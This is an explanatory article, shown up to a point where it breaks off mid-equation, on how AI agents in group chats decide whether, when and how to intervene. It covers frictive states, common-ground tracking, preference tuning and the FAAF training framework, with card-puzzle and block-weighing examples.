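# When AI agents should step in: intervention policies in human-AI teams

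## What is an intervention policy, and what must an agent in a team decide?

Language models mostly work for one person at a time, who types a request and judges the reply. Companies and researchers now also place models in group conversations, where several people work on a shared task and most messages contain no request for the model. The model may still have something useful to add, such as a fact that nobody else has or an observation that two people are misunderstanding each other, but it can also be a nuisance.

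An intervention is an unrequested contribution by an agent to a task that other people or agents are doing together. The agent that makes it is called the intervention agent. In research on this subject, it usually leaves solving the task to the collaborators, who can be people or, in simulations, other language models. An intervention policy is the rule or trained model that determines, from the conversation so far, whether the agent stays silent or intervenes, and which intervention it makes.

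### Four decisions in a card puzzle

Much of the research uses the Wason card selection task, a reasoning puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The group has to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other" by turning over as few cards as possible.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the answer is A and 7, the two cards that could have that pair. The A could have an odd number on its back, and the 7 could have a vowel. The D can't break the rule because the rule doesn't apply to consonants. The 4 can't break it either, because a vowel on its back would fit the rule and a consonant would fall outside it.

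Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are solving this in a text chat that also includes a language model. Ana wants to turn over only the A. Ben wants to turn over A and 4, since the rule is about vowels and even numbers. Chloe thinks Ben's answer sounds right. Ana then accepts A and 4. Nobody has mentioned the 7 or asked the model anything.

The model has to work out whether there is a problem. A model that knows the solution can easily detect the wrong answer. Ana's change of mind is harder to interpret, because she dropped a correct view of the 4 without hearing a reason, yet the words on the screen express agreement. Researchers use the term "frictive state" for a point at which members hold conflicting beliefs about something relevant, and recognising one is a research problem of its own.

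Then the model has to decide whether to speak. A problem alone doesn't justify speaking, because the group may correct its own error (self-repair). Ana was right about the 4 and may say so in her next message. If she does, the group has lost nothing by the model's silence, whereas an interruption takes up some of everyone's attention.

The agent must also decide when to speak. Right after Ben's proposal, a question about the 4 would be an ordinary part of the discussion. Once Chloe and Ana have agreed, the same question reopens a matter that all three think is settled, and after they submit their answer, it is useless.

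Finally, the model must decide what to say. It could announce that the answer is A and 7, which is the quickest way to correct the group if the group believes it. Or it could ask which letter on the back of the 4 would break the rule, which leaves the reasoning to the group and gives them another chance to consider Ana's original view. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) studies contributions like this question, which it calls friction interventions. They prompt a group to slow down and re-examine its beliefs without giving it the answer.

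An agent can get some of these decisions right and others wrong. An agent that notices every error and announces each one immediately has solved only the detection problem. A question about the D wastes everybody's time even if it is perfectly timed. This affects how to read the evidence, because an experiment that makes the agent speak at fixed points can measure the quality of what it says but not its judgement about whether to speak.

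### Policies in research and in products

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where it means a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For an agent in a chat, the situation is the conversation so far, and the actions are writing any possible message or writing nothing. A policy can be as simple as "Reply only when someone types my name", which leaves the people in the chat to decide whether and when the agent speaks.

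Claude Tag, a product that places Anthropic's language model Claude in Slack channels, shows what changes when the agent takes over those decisions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), a small classifier used to read each new message on its own and decide whether Claude should act. The announcement illustrates the weakness of that design with two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are investigating the same bug. Priya has a theory about the cause and Devon has the evidence for it. Neither asks for help, so the classifier correctly does nothing in response to each message, but someone who read the two messages together would see that there is work to do.

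Since August 2026, Claude has used context from across the channel, its memory and any standing instructions to choose among four moves: a short reply in the channel, longer work in a separate thread, passing the message to work already under way, or silence. Anthropic's criteria for grading these choices include how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better placed to respond. Anthropic reports that Claude is roughly 30% better at judging when to respond unprompted, but this is the company's figure for its own product, and the announcement does not explain how it was measured. The old policy failed on Priya and Devon because of the information available to it, so a better threshold on single messages would not have helped.

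Any member of the channel can switch off automatic responses, after which Claude speaks only when someone tags it. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, the documentation for the product's public beta, also describes a written instruction with the same effect, which any member can save to the channel's memory and which then applies to everyone's threads. One member's preference can therefore become the policy for the whole team. OpenAI's workspace agents can answer relevant follow-ups in a Slack thread after a first mention, but the agent's creator controls that setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*.

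OpenAI had earlier tried the idea with a general audience. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, which OpenAI extended worldwide within days. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. It did not use anyone's personal memory in the group or form new memories there. The Japanese technology outlet ASCII.jp described a switch for automatic responses that, when on, let ChatGPT join in without being mentioned. OpenAI is now retiring the feature. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, although members of existing ones can still write where messaging is enabled. OpenAI's stated reason is to keep the product simple, which doesn't show whether people liked the interventions.

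There is little research on learned intervention policies for groups. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on AI systems that adapt to the people they work with. Nine have a learned policy for intervening, and six use rules or thresholds. Twelve deal with groups. Eight of those include an intervention at the level of the group, and only two connect such an intervention to a rich model of the group's state. The reviewers selected works to cover the range of mechanisms rather than the whole literature, so these counts describe only their sample.

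The same review gives a reason not to assume that more intervention is better. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which a human and an AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Most of this evidence concerns advice to one person, so it applies only loosely to groups.

### Common ground and the Weights Task

Common ground is the set of task-relevant propositions that every member of a group accepts and knows the others accept. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and the psychologist Herbert Clark. Nath and colleagues use it to define frictive states.

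A belief is common ground only if the members also know each other to accept it. If Ana and Chloe both privately doubt the 4 but neither has said so, they share a belief that is not common ground, and neither can count on the other's support in questioning Ben. A survey of private opinions would show a majority against the 4 even as the group turned it over. An agent that follows the chat could make the opposite mistake and treat "Turn over A and 4" as common ground after Ana's last message, when she may only have stopped arguing.

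The other task that much of the research uses, the Weights Task, shows how common ground accumulates. Three people use a balance scale to deduce the weights of five coloured blocks. The scale only compares weights, so the group needs to know one weight to start. Once everyone accepts that the red block weighs 10 grams, they can deduce that blue also weighs 10, because the two balance. Red and blue together balance green, so green weighs 20. Red and green balance purple, so purple weighs 30, and green and purple balance yellow, so yellow weighs 50.

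Each step depends on what the group accepted earlier. Suppose someone misreads the scale and the group settles on 30 grams for green. The next comparison is accurate, but the group still gets 40 for purple because it adds its wrong value for green to the 10 for red. It then gets 70 for yellow. Questioning the value for green takes little effort just after the group has weighed it, but much more two blocks later, when the members also have to redo purple and yellow.

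The tasks make different demands on an agent. In the card task, people have all the relevant information from the start and disagree about logic. Researchers usually take this task from DeliData, a collection of chats from groups of two to six people who first answer alone and then deliberate in text. In the Weights Task, people discover information as they work, and they communicate by gesturing and moving blocks as well as by talking, so a speech transcript misses part of the exchange.

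DeliData also gives a rough idea of how often people intervene on each other. Nath and colleagues count 17,110 utterances in 500 groups, with an average of 3.46 probing interventions per group, or about one utterance in ten.

Both tasks have a single correct answer, which researchers like because it lets them check whether an intervention left the group better off. Most teams, such as those choosing a supplier or drafting a plan, have no such answer to check against. An agent that does well on the block and card tasks has shown its skill in a setting where it is unusually clear what counts as a problem.

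### Preference tuning

A language model already has a policy in the technical sense, because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ given a prompt $x$. It can learn an intervention policy through preference tuning, which shifts these probabilities using examples in which one response was better than another.

It starts from a model that can already write sensible replies, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model produces two responses to the same prompt $x$, and a judge picks the better one. The better response is the winner, $y_w$, and the other is the loser, $y_l$. In the card puzzle, the prompt could be the chat up to Ana's last message, the winner a question about the back of the 4, and the loser "sounds good, go ahead". Many such triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ make up the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

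To learn from the pairs one needs a theory of where the judgements come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

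Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

The aim is then a tuned model $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters) that earns a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

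Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the tuned model's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It is included because a reward estimated from a limited set of responses is reliable only for similar responses. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximize that reward can drift into text that nobody ever judged, or collapse into repeating a single high-scoring reply.

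This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model asks about the 4 with probability 20% and gives the answer with probability 80%, and asking has a reward one point higher. The probability of asking rises to 40% with $\beta = 1$ and to 93% with $\beta = 0.25$.

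The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response that the reference model rarely gives needs a much higher reward to become likely. If the reference model stays silent one time in a thousand and $\beta = 1$, silence needs a reward almost seven points higher than speech to become equally likely. A habit of always answering is therefore hard to train away while the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

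The older way to reach this solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the judgements and then trains the language model against it by trial and error. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model only uses differences between two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, and it contains no separate reward model:

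$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is now averaged over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The ratio $\rho$ is a response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, and the loss uses it once for the winner and once for the loser. At the start both ratios equal one, so their logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, then with $\beta = 1$ the value of $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same change raises $\sigma$ only to 0.53, so the probabilities must change much more before the loss levels off. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*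 (2025) points out that the KL constraint still enters through the reference model in the two ratios.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This weighting seems to matter, because the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed it.

### One prompt, one judge, one response

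Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as the older approach. In each task, the model receives a prompt and produces a response, and a judge compares that response with another. Nath and colleagues point out that the common tuning methods were developed in such single-user settings, and a team differs from these settings in all three respects.

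In a team, the prompt is a record of several people who believe different things. Developers can and do use the whole chat as $x$, but the loss treats it as one string of text. Whether the model keeps track of who believes what depends on what the training pairs reward.

The assumption of a single judge comes more from the mathematics than from the labelling. Datasets often pool many people's judgements, and the Bradley-Terry model treats them all as noisy reports of one hidden score. Suppose that Ana always prefers the question, Ben always prefers the answer, and the dataset contains equally many judgements from each. The loss is then smallest when the two replies keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, just as it would be if neither Ana nor Ben had a preference.

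A person judging a summary sees the finished product, whereas the effect of an intervention depends on how other people interpret it. In an example from Nath and colleagues, the agent suggests turning over an odd-numbered card but does not add that the even one should be left alone. The group turns over A, 7 and 4, and fails because that is no longer the smallest set. Nath and colleagues prove that DPO and a related method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), give optimal behaviour only if nobody modifies the agent's action before it takes effect.

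Some training data also leaves out the option of staying silent. To build training pairs for their own agents, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write several candidate interventions at every turn of a simulated conversation and score them from 1 to 10. They then paired the best with the worst. Because both are things to say, an agent can learn from the pairs which question to ask Ana, but not whether to let her speak first.

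## How does an agent recognise a disagreement worth raising?

In the card puzzle, Ana wanted to leave the 4 alone and Ben wanted to turn it over. An agent reading their chat has to notice the disagreement, and then needs a reason to think it matters. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) say a group is in a frictive state when one member believes a relevant proposition $p$ and another sees evidence against it. They call the state functionally frictive if this lack of common ground also holds up the task, or creates a significant risk of failure unless the group resolves it.

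Seeing evidence against $p$ is a weaker condition than believing that $p$ is false, since a person can notice a problem with a claim and still be undecided. It is more useful to an agent because it also covers doubts that haven't become opposing views.

### The conflict over the 4

Just before Ana gives way, the three answers imply these beliefs about which cards to turn over:

| Card | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Correct |
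|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | turn | turn | turn | turn |
| D | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| 4 | leave | turn | turn | leave |
| 7 | leave | leave | leave | turn |

The group agrees on turning over the A and leaving the D and the 7. They disagree about the proposition $p$, "We need to turn over the 4", which Ben and Chloe believe and Ana rejects. The entries for the D and the 7 are less certain than the rest because nobody mentioned either card, so an agent can only infer those beliefs from what the answers leave out.

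Whether this frictive state is functional depends on the measure of success. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), the paper that introduced the collection of card-task chats, scores answers in two ways. The finer score gives a quarter of a point for each card that a person treats correctly, so Ben's answer earns 0.5 and Ana's 0.75, and it matters who wins the argument. The strict score gives one point for the exact answer and zero for anything else, so both answers earn zero because they leave out the 7. A question about the 4 could still help, since anyone who works out why the 4 can't break the rule is close to seeing why the 7 can.

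An agent can safely ignore some disagreements. If Ben and Chloe disagreed about whether the D card has an even number on its back, their disagreement wouldn't affect the task, because the rule doesn't cover consonants.

When Ana gives way, the frictive state ends only if Ben has actually persuaded her. Karadzhov and colleagues found that groups sometimes convince a member to change a correct answer, which happened in 4% of their dialogues.

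### Three ways to represent what people believe

Researchers have tried formal logic, running lists of what a group has accepted, and plain descriptions in words.

The logic is evidence-based dynamic epistemic logic. It represents beliefs through possible worlds, which are complete ways the facts could be. For example, the green block might weigh 20 grams in one world and 30 in another. The notation distinguishes having evidence for a proposition, $[E]\varphi$, from believing it, $[B]\varphi$. A person can have evidence both for and against $\varphi$, but only a consistent body of evidence supports a belief. The logic is dynamic because each announcement removes the worlds in which it is false. In this notation, Ben has $[B]p$ and Ana has $[E]\neg p$, which is the definition of a frictive state.

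Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, turn the conflict into a quantity. For a person $a$ with a set of possible worlds $B_a$, a new proposition $\varphi$ and a set of worlds $E$ that fit the evidence, they define

$$\text{alignment}(\varphi, B_a, E) = \frac{|\{w \in B_a : w \models \varphi\} \cap E|}{|B_a|}$$

Alignment is the share of the worlds a person considers possible in which $\varphi$ is true and which also fit the evidence. Friction is proportional to one minus the alignment. If someone considers five weights possible for the green block and hears that it weighs 20 grams, which the evidence allows, then alignment is 0.2 and friction is 0.8. Once that person has ruled out the other four weights, friction is zero.

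Obiso and colleagues apply the idea to recorded conversations by using vectors with one number per block. "Red and blue weigh 10" becomes [10, 10, 0, 0, 0], and "blue doesn't weigh 10" becomes [0, −10, 0, 0, 0]. They measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here it is −0.71, which indicates a conflict. The encoding works less well when speakers give different weights for the same block. "Green weighs 20" and "green weighs 30" become vectors that point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, as if the speakers agreed.

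Any such model also needs a way to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Obiso and colleagues assume that people believe in what they do, and believe what they say and what they see. Under the second assumption, Ana believes in turning over the 4 as soon as she types that she does.

Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, earlier built a system on a simplified version of the same logic. It keeps three lists for a group doing the Weights Task: open questions, propositions with some evidence, and facts that everyone believes. The first list starts with 25 questions, one for each combination of five blocks and five possible weights. A classifier uses words, tone of voice, gestures and actions to predict what kind of move a person has just made, such as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt. A second component extracts the proposition. Fixed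 rules then update the lists, so that a statement moves a proposition to the evidence list and an acceptance moves it to the list of facts.

In one exchange from the dataset, Participant 3 puts the red and blue blocks on the scale and says that they look fairly equal. Participant 1 replies "yeah, I suppose", and "red equals blue" becomes a fact. Participant 3 then says that each weighs 10 grams. Participant 1 says "wait, let's see", which counts as a doubt, so that proposition stays on the evidence list. An agent could find this frictive state without modelling anyone's mind in detail.

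The weak point is the acceptance rule. Khebour and colleagues define a fact as something all participants believe, yet one person's lukewarm "I suppose" was enough to create a fact in a group of three. The labels are also uncertain, since two annotators who marked the same moves reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *TRACE* (2025) reports that its system for tracking common ground live follows the open questions fairly well but struggles to put evidence and facts at the right level. Some propositions reached the evidence list but never became facts, so an agent that relied on those lists would reopen matters the group had settled.

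Nath and colleagues replaced the lists with ordinary sentences. They gave GPT-4o short stretches of conversation, 15 utterances at a time for the card task and 10 for the Weights Task, and asked it to describe any frictive state. They then trained their agent on the descriptions. For the puzzle above, a description might read, "Ana thinks the 4 is irrelevant, while Ben thinks they must check it because the rule mentions even numbers." This includes Ben's reason, which the table leaves out. The method needs no prepared list of propositions, so it could work for a team drafting a plan.

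The drawback is that nobody can verify such a sentence by rule. A model can attribute a belief to Ana that she never held, and the sentence will read just as well. A card-task chat averages 28 utterances, so a stretch of 15 can miss what someone said at the beginning. Nath and colleagues had people choose the better of two interventions for 100 samples, which tests the interventions but not the descriptions of belief behind them.

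### When everyone is wrong together

The largest error in the example is the 7, but there is no frictive state about it. By definition, a frictive state requires two positions, and all three members want to leave the 7 alone.

None of the three representations fixes this. Khebour and colleagues treat whatever the group believes as fact. Obiso and colleagues describe a procedure that adds evidence or rewords propositions until average friction falls below a threshold, at which point the group has reached "equilibrium". A group that agrees on A and 4 can be in equilibrium without the 7 entering the calculation, because nobody raised it. Asking a language model to describe conflicts doesn't help either, because the group agrees.

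Shared errors are common in this task. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) calls the vowel and the even number "the Lure" because intuition suggests that answer. Only 11% of participants in DeliData were right on their own. If members' answers were independent, about 70% of three-person groups would begin with nobody right. But in 43.8% of the groups where at least one member was right after the discussion, nobody had been right before it.

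An agent can catch a shared error by solving the problem itself. It then acts like another member who sees evidence against what the others believe. This works for card puzzles, and it will work wherever the model is reliably better informed than the group. But a team choosing a supplier may have no member, human or AI, who is reliably better informed than the rest.

### Frictive policy optimization

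An agent that finds a conflict must still decide whether to raise it. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2026) treats this as a control problem under risk, in which the agent chooses actions over time to steer a situation it can only partly observe. The paper defines a frictive intervention as a deliberate act that delays the task to reduce some risk, which excludes vague hedging. The main kinds are clarification (asking for a missing detail), verification (checking an assumption), challenge (disputing a false premise), redirection (reframing a badly posed task), refusal, and comments on the agent's own uncertainty.

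The policy has two parts. Given the history $h$, the agent first picks a kind of action $a$ and then writes an utterance $y$:

$$\pi(a, y \mid h) = \pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid h)\;\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid h, a)$$

Ordinary preference tuning merges these into one step. Separating them makes it possible to train the choice of action directly.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy also distinguish productive from unproductive friction, and score an utterance by the difference, $F = F^+ - F^-$. Productive friction, $F^+$, is the uncertainty that the agent expects an intervention to remove. Unproductive friction, $F^-$, is a weighted sum of four failures: confidence that doesn't match accuracy, contradiction of what came before, hazard, and "value conflict" (settling on one interpretation of what somebody wanted without saying so). Despite its name, $F^-$ mostly measures how bad an answer is, as a proxy for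 the true risk, which the agent can't observe.

The agent's aim is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, C_{\text{fric}} - \eta\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{risk}}\big)\Big]$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the value of progress on the task, $C_{\text{fric}}$ the cost of interrupting, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{risk}}$ the expected harm from errors. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set how much interruption and risk count, and $\gamma$ discounts later turns. A threshold follows: asking a question beats answering directly if $\lambda\, C_{\text{fric}} < \eta\, \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the question lowers expected future risk.

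Suppose the penalty for a wrong submission is 10 points and both weights are 1. The group has a 60% chance of submitting a wrong answer if the agent does nothing and a 45% chance if the agent asks about the 4. Asking lowers the expected loss by 1.5 points, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for interrupting is smaller than that. Now suppose Ana is quite likely to bring up the 4 again herself, so the chance of a wrong answer without the question is only 48%. The benefit of asking falls to 0.3 points, and silence is probably better. The chance that the group will correct itself therefore matters as much as the size of the error.

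The inequality leaves out $R_{\text{task}}$, so it is correct only if asking sacrifices no task reward. The formal list of actions is also limited to answering, clarifying, verifying, redirecting and refusing, with answering as the equivalent of not intervening. That suits an assistant that has just been asked a question, but in a group chat the usual alternative to intervening is silence, which isn't on the list.

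Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy outline four ways to train such a policy. The first adds $F$ to the reward when the estimated risk is high. The second builds preference pairs from $F$, and Nath and colleagues place their own method in this family. The third ranks whole conversations. The fourth lets the tuned model move further from the original model in situations where the original seems unreliable.

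The paper acknowledges that it has no large-scale results for any of the four. It illustrates the framework with a builder who hears "Place the red block on the tall stack next to the blue one" when there are two tall stacks and two blue blocks. It argues that the score for acting at once is "high" and the score for asking is "low", but it doesn't measure either. The framework makes clear what an agent should weigh, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can estimate the quantities well enough to use the threshold.

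### Agreement about different things

In the block example, the agent can see that the instruction is ambiguous. Disagreements are harder to recognise when two people see different things and the words seem clear to at least one of them. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, SIGDIAL 2026) studies this with the HCRC MapTask, a set of recorded conversations in which a "giver" describes a route to a "follower" whose map is slightly different. If the giver's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows one, "Go to the parked van" can send the follower to the wrong place. Both accept the sentence, so a list of shared propositions would record agreement. Zhu and colleagues therefore define frictive states relative to what each person can see.

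Of 13,077 references to landmarks, 1.8% led to misunderstanding. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both maps and 12.0% for those that appeared twice on one map. Speakers usually sorted out these confusions, but in 39% of the series of references to a duplicated landmark, they reached a shared understanding and later lost it, compared with 10% for landmarks that were the same on both maps. An agent would therefore have to remember an ambiguity even after the speakers had resolved it.

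Zhu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5, Qwen3.6 and Llama-4-Scout could detect the problem in 200 references. All three did much better with only the giver's map than with both maps, by 0.47 to 0.69 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. However, the tasks differed. With both maps, the task was to determine whether the speakers meant the same landmark. With only the giver's map, it was to determine whether the expression was ambiguous on that map, which amounts to finding a duplicate.

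In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues reported a further test with Qwen3.6 that used the same question throughout. When asked whether the speakers meant the same landmark, the model scored 0.41 with the giver's map, 0.11 with the follower's and 0.37 with both. It did poorly in every condition, and seeing only one map gave little or no advantage. Adding the second map did lower its score on whether the expression was ambiguous, from 0.95 with the giver's map to 0.63 with both, but that is a narrower finding than "one perspective is better than two".

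Zhu and colleagues also checked which detected conflicts the speakers later repaired. The speakers repaired 13 of the sample's 43 contradictions within the next five references. When GPT-5 read each map separately and flagged any difference between its two readings, it caught all 13. With both maps together, it caught 12. A smaller model, Gemma-4, caught all 13 with the maps separate but only 5 with them together. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every reference would also have caught all 13. The other 30 contradictions are more important for an intervention agent, because people fixed these 13 by themselves.

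### How often people do this unaided

Natural friction is even rarer than Nath and colleagues' average of 3.46 probing utterances per DeliData group suggests. Karadzhov and colleagues' original annotations cover 14,003 utterances, of which 1,739 are probing, or 3.48 per group. But 785 of these are moderation, such as "Let's discuss our initial solutions", which leaves 954 that probe someone's reasoning or solution, fewer than two per group. Only 111 utterances express disagreement, compared with 2,048 that express agreement. Nath and colleagues report a higher total of 17,110 utterances, possibly because the transcripts also log card clicks and submissions.

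Descriptions of the group sizes conflict as well. The original paper reports 1,579 participants, an average of 3.16 per group, and includes two-person chats. *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), by the same researchers, gives a range of two to five. Yet Nath and colleagues and *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* (2024) both describe 500 groups of five, which would require 2,500 people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) counts 1,974 participants. The original paper's figures are the safest to use for group size. Group size matters because a pair has no third person, like Chloe, to turn one person's opinion into a majority. Pairs also gained less from discussion, improving by 0.10 points on the finer score, compared with 0.14 for larger groups.

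The Weights Task recordings cover only ten groups of three people and last almost three hours in total. Nath and colleagues found an average of about four friction interventions per group, or roughly 40 overall. They report a kappa of 0.632, which they call substantial agreement, but it compares the annotators' initial labels with the final ones they settled on together. It therefore measures how well the initial labels held up in discussion, rather than how well independent annotators agree. Every group eventually found the right weights, so the recordings can show friction slowing a group down but include no case where it made a group fail.

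Because explicit disagreement is rare, a detector with high accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. Only 0.8% of the utterances in DeliData contain explicit disagreement. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the other utterances would raise about 14 false alarms for every disagreement it caught.

These counts include only what people said, and frictive states may be much more common. People often disagree by proposing a different answer without saying "I disagree". Probing is rare, but it may be useful. In groups that reached the correct answer although nobody had started with it, 17.3% of utterances were probing, compared with 14.4% in groups where someone had known it from the start. This is a correlation, and groups that are already thinking hard may ask more questions.

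### Disagreement in learning groups

A teacher might not want to remove disagreement at all, because students can learn from having to defend an answer. *Exploring Disagreement as a Dialogue Policy*, Bradford's 2026 proposal for a doctoral study, reviews research in which conflict about a task sometimes helps learning and sometimes disrupts it, apparently depending on how the group handles it. Students can also get stuck in unproductive negotiation. Bradford suggests using disagreement as the signal for an agent to step in.

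In the planned study, groups of four will build a Lego structure. Three members will each have different information about the target structure, and the fourth will build it. In one condition, the agent intervenes every seven utterances. Bradford chose seven because five felt too frequent and ten too far apart. In the other, the agent intervenes when a language model detects disagreement. She will compare the two conditions on speed, the accuracy of the structure and the participants' experience. There are no results yet.

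One of her examples is the reverse of the two vans. One participant says a block is red and another insists it is orange, and the builder puts down a red one, removes it and tries orange. Both participants are right, because they are talking about different corners. Asking which corner each of them means would help, but asking them to reconsider the colour would make things worse.

Bradford's argument is mainly about disagreements that are escalating or going unresolved, but the agent will act on any disagreement it detects, including those the group was about to settle. The two conditions may also produce different numbers of interventions, so a difference in results could come from how often the agent speaks instead of when. The fixed schedule does have one advantage over waiting for disagreement, because an agent that speaks every seven utterances will sometimes do so while the whole group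 agrees on a wrong answer.

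## How is a language model trained to intervene in a disagreement?

An agent that has noticed the disagreement over the 4 still needs to say something useful about it. The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), published by Nath and colleagues in 2025, teaches a language model to do this. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first empirical implementation of frictive policy optimization.

FAAF is a form of preference tuning. GPT-4o writes better and worse interventions for thousands of frictive states, and a much smaller model learns to favour the better ones. DPO compares two responses to a single prompt, whereas FAAF compares each pair twice, with and without a description of the frictive state in the prompt.

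### The training pairs

Because friction is rare in real transcripts, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training examples. Each example contains the chat so far ($x$), a description of the frictive state ($\phi$), a preferred intervention ($f_w$) and a less preferred one ($f_l$).

For the card task, GPT-4o read stretches of DeliData chats. For each frictive state it found, it wrote both interventions, gave a reason for each and scored them from 1 to 10. This produced 6,238 pairs. Nath and colleagues then made new versions of each pair by replacing the cards throughout with others of the same kind, such as A and 6 with E and 8, which keeps the logic of the puzzle the same. This brought the total to 68,618 pairs, eleven times as many, so the dataset contains far fewer distinct disagreements than pairs.

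The Weights Task has only ten recordings, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate entire conversations for it. Each of the three participants had one of 15 personality traits, such as assertiveness, anxiety or modesty, which allows 3,375 combinations. At each frictive state, GPT-4o wrote and scored six interventions, and the researchers paired the lowest-scoring one with those that scored higher. They report 56,698 training pairs in the main text and 56,689 in the appendix. The simulated conversations are more alike than the real ones, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.61 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The researchers kept the real recordings for testing.

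In one item from those recordings, the participants have assumed that the blocks' weights go up in steps of ten grams. The preferred intervention is to ask whether they should double-check this, and to add that the purple block may not fit the pattern. The less preferred one is to speculate that the weights could be random, such as 10, 15 or 25 grams. The first is clearly more sensible, but the group's assumption is correct and the purple block does fit. An intervention can therefore be preferred even though it casts doubt on something true. This isn't always a fault, because checking a true belief can turn it into common ground, but it does take time.

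GPT-4o had access to the correct answers when it wrote and scored the interventions. For DeliData, it was also instructed to write one preferred and one less preferred intervention. The gap between the average scores, 8.03 and 3.96, is therefore partly due to that instruction. On the simulated Weights Task, where GPT-4o ranked six candidates, the averages are closer, at 8.48 and 6.01.

In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath and colleagues describe the DeliData pairs differently. GPT-4o plays both the group and the agent for 15 turns in each of 400 dialogues, which gives 6,000 pairs before the card swaps. The final total of 68,618 and the average scores are the same as in the first paper. Since that total is a multiple of 6,238 but not of 6,000, the first paper's account is probably correct for this dataset.

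### A game between two policies

The mathematics behind FAAF starts with two policies. The frictive-state policy $\pi_\phi$ reads the chat and writes a description of a conflict. The intervention policy $\pi_f$ reads the chat and the description and writes an intervention. They have opposite goals:

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{P}(f \succ \phi \mid x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_f \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid \phi, x\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x\big]\Big]$$

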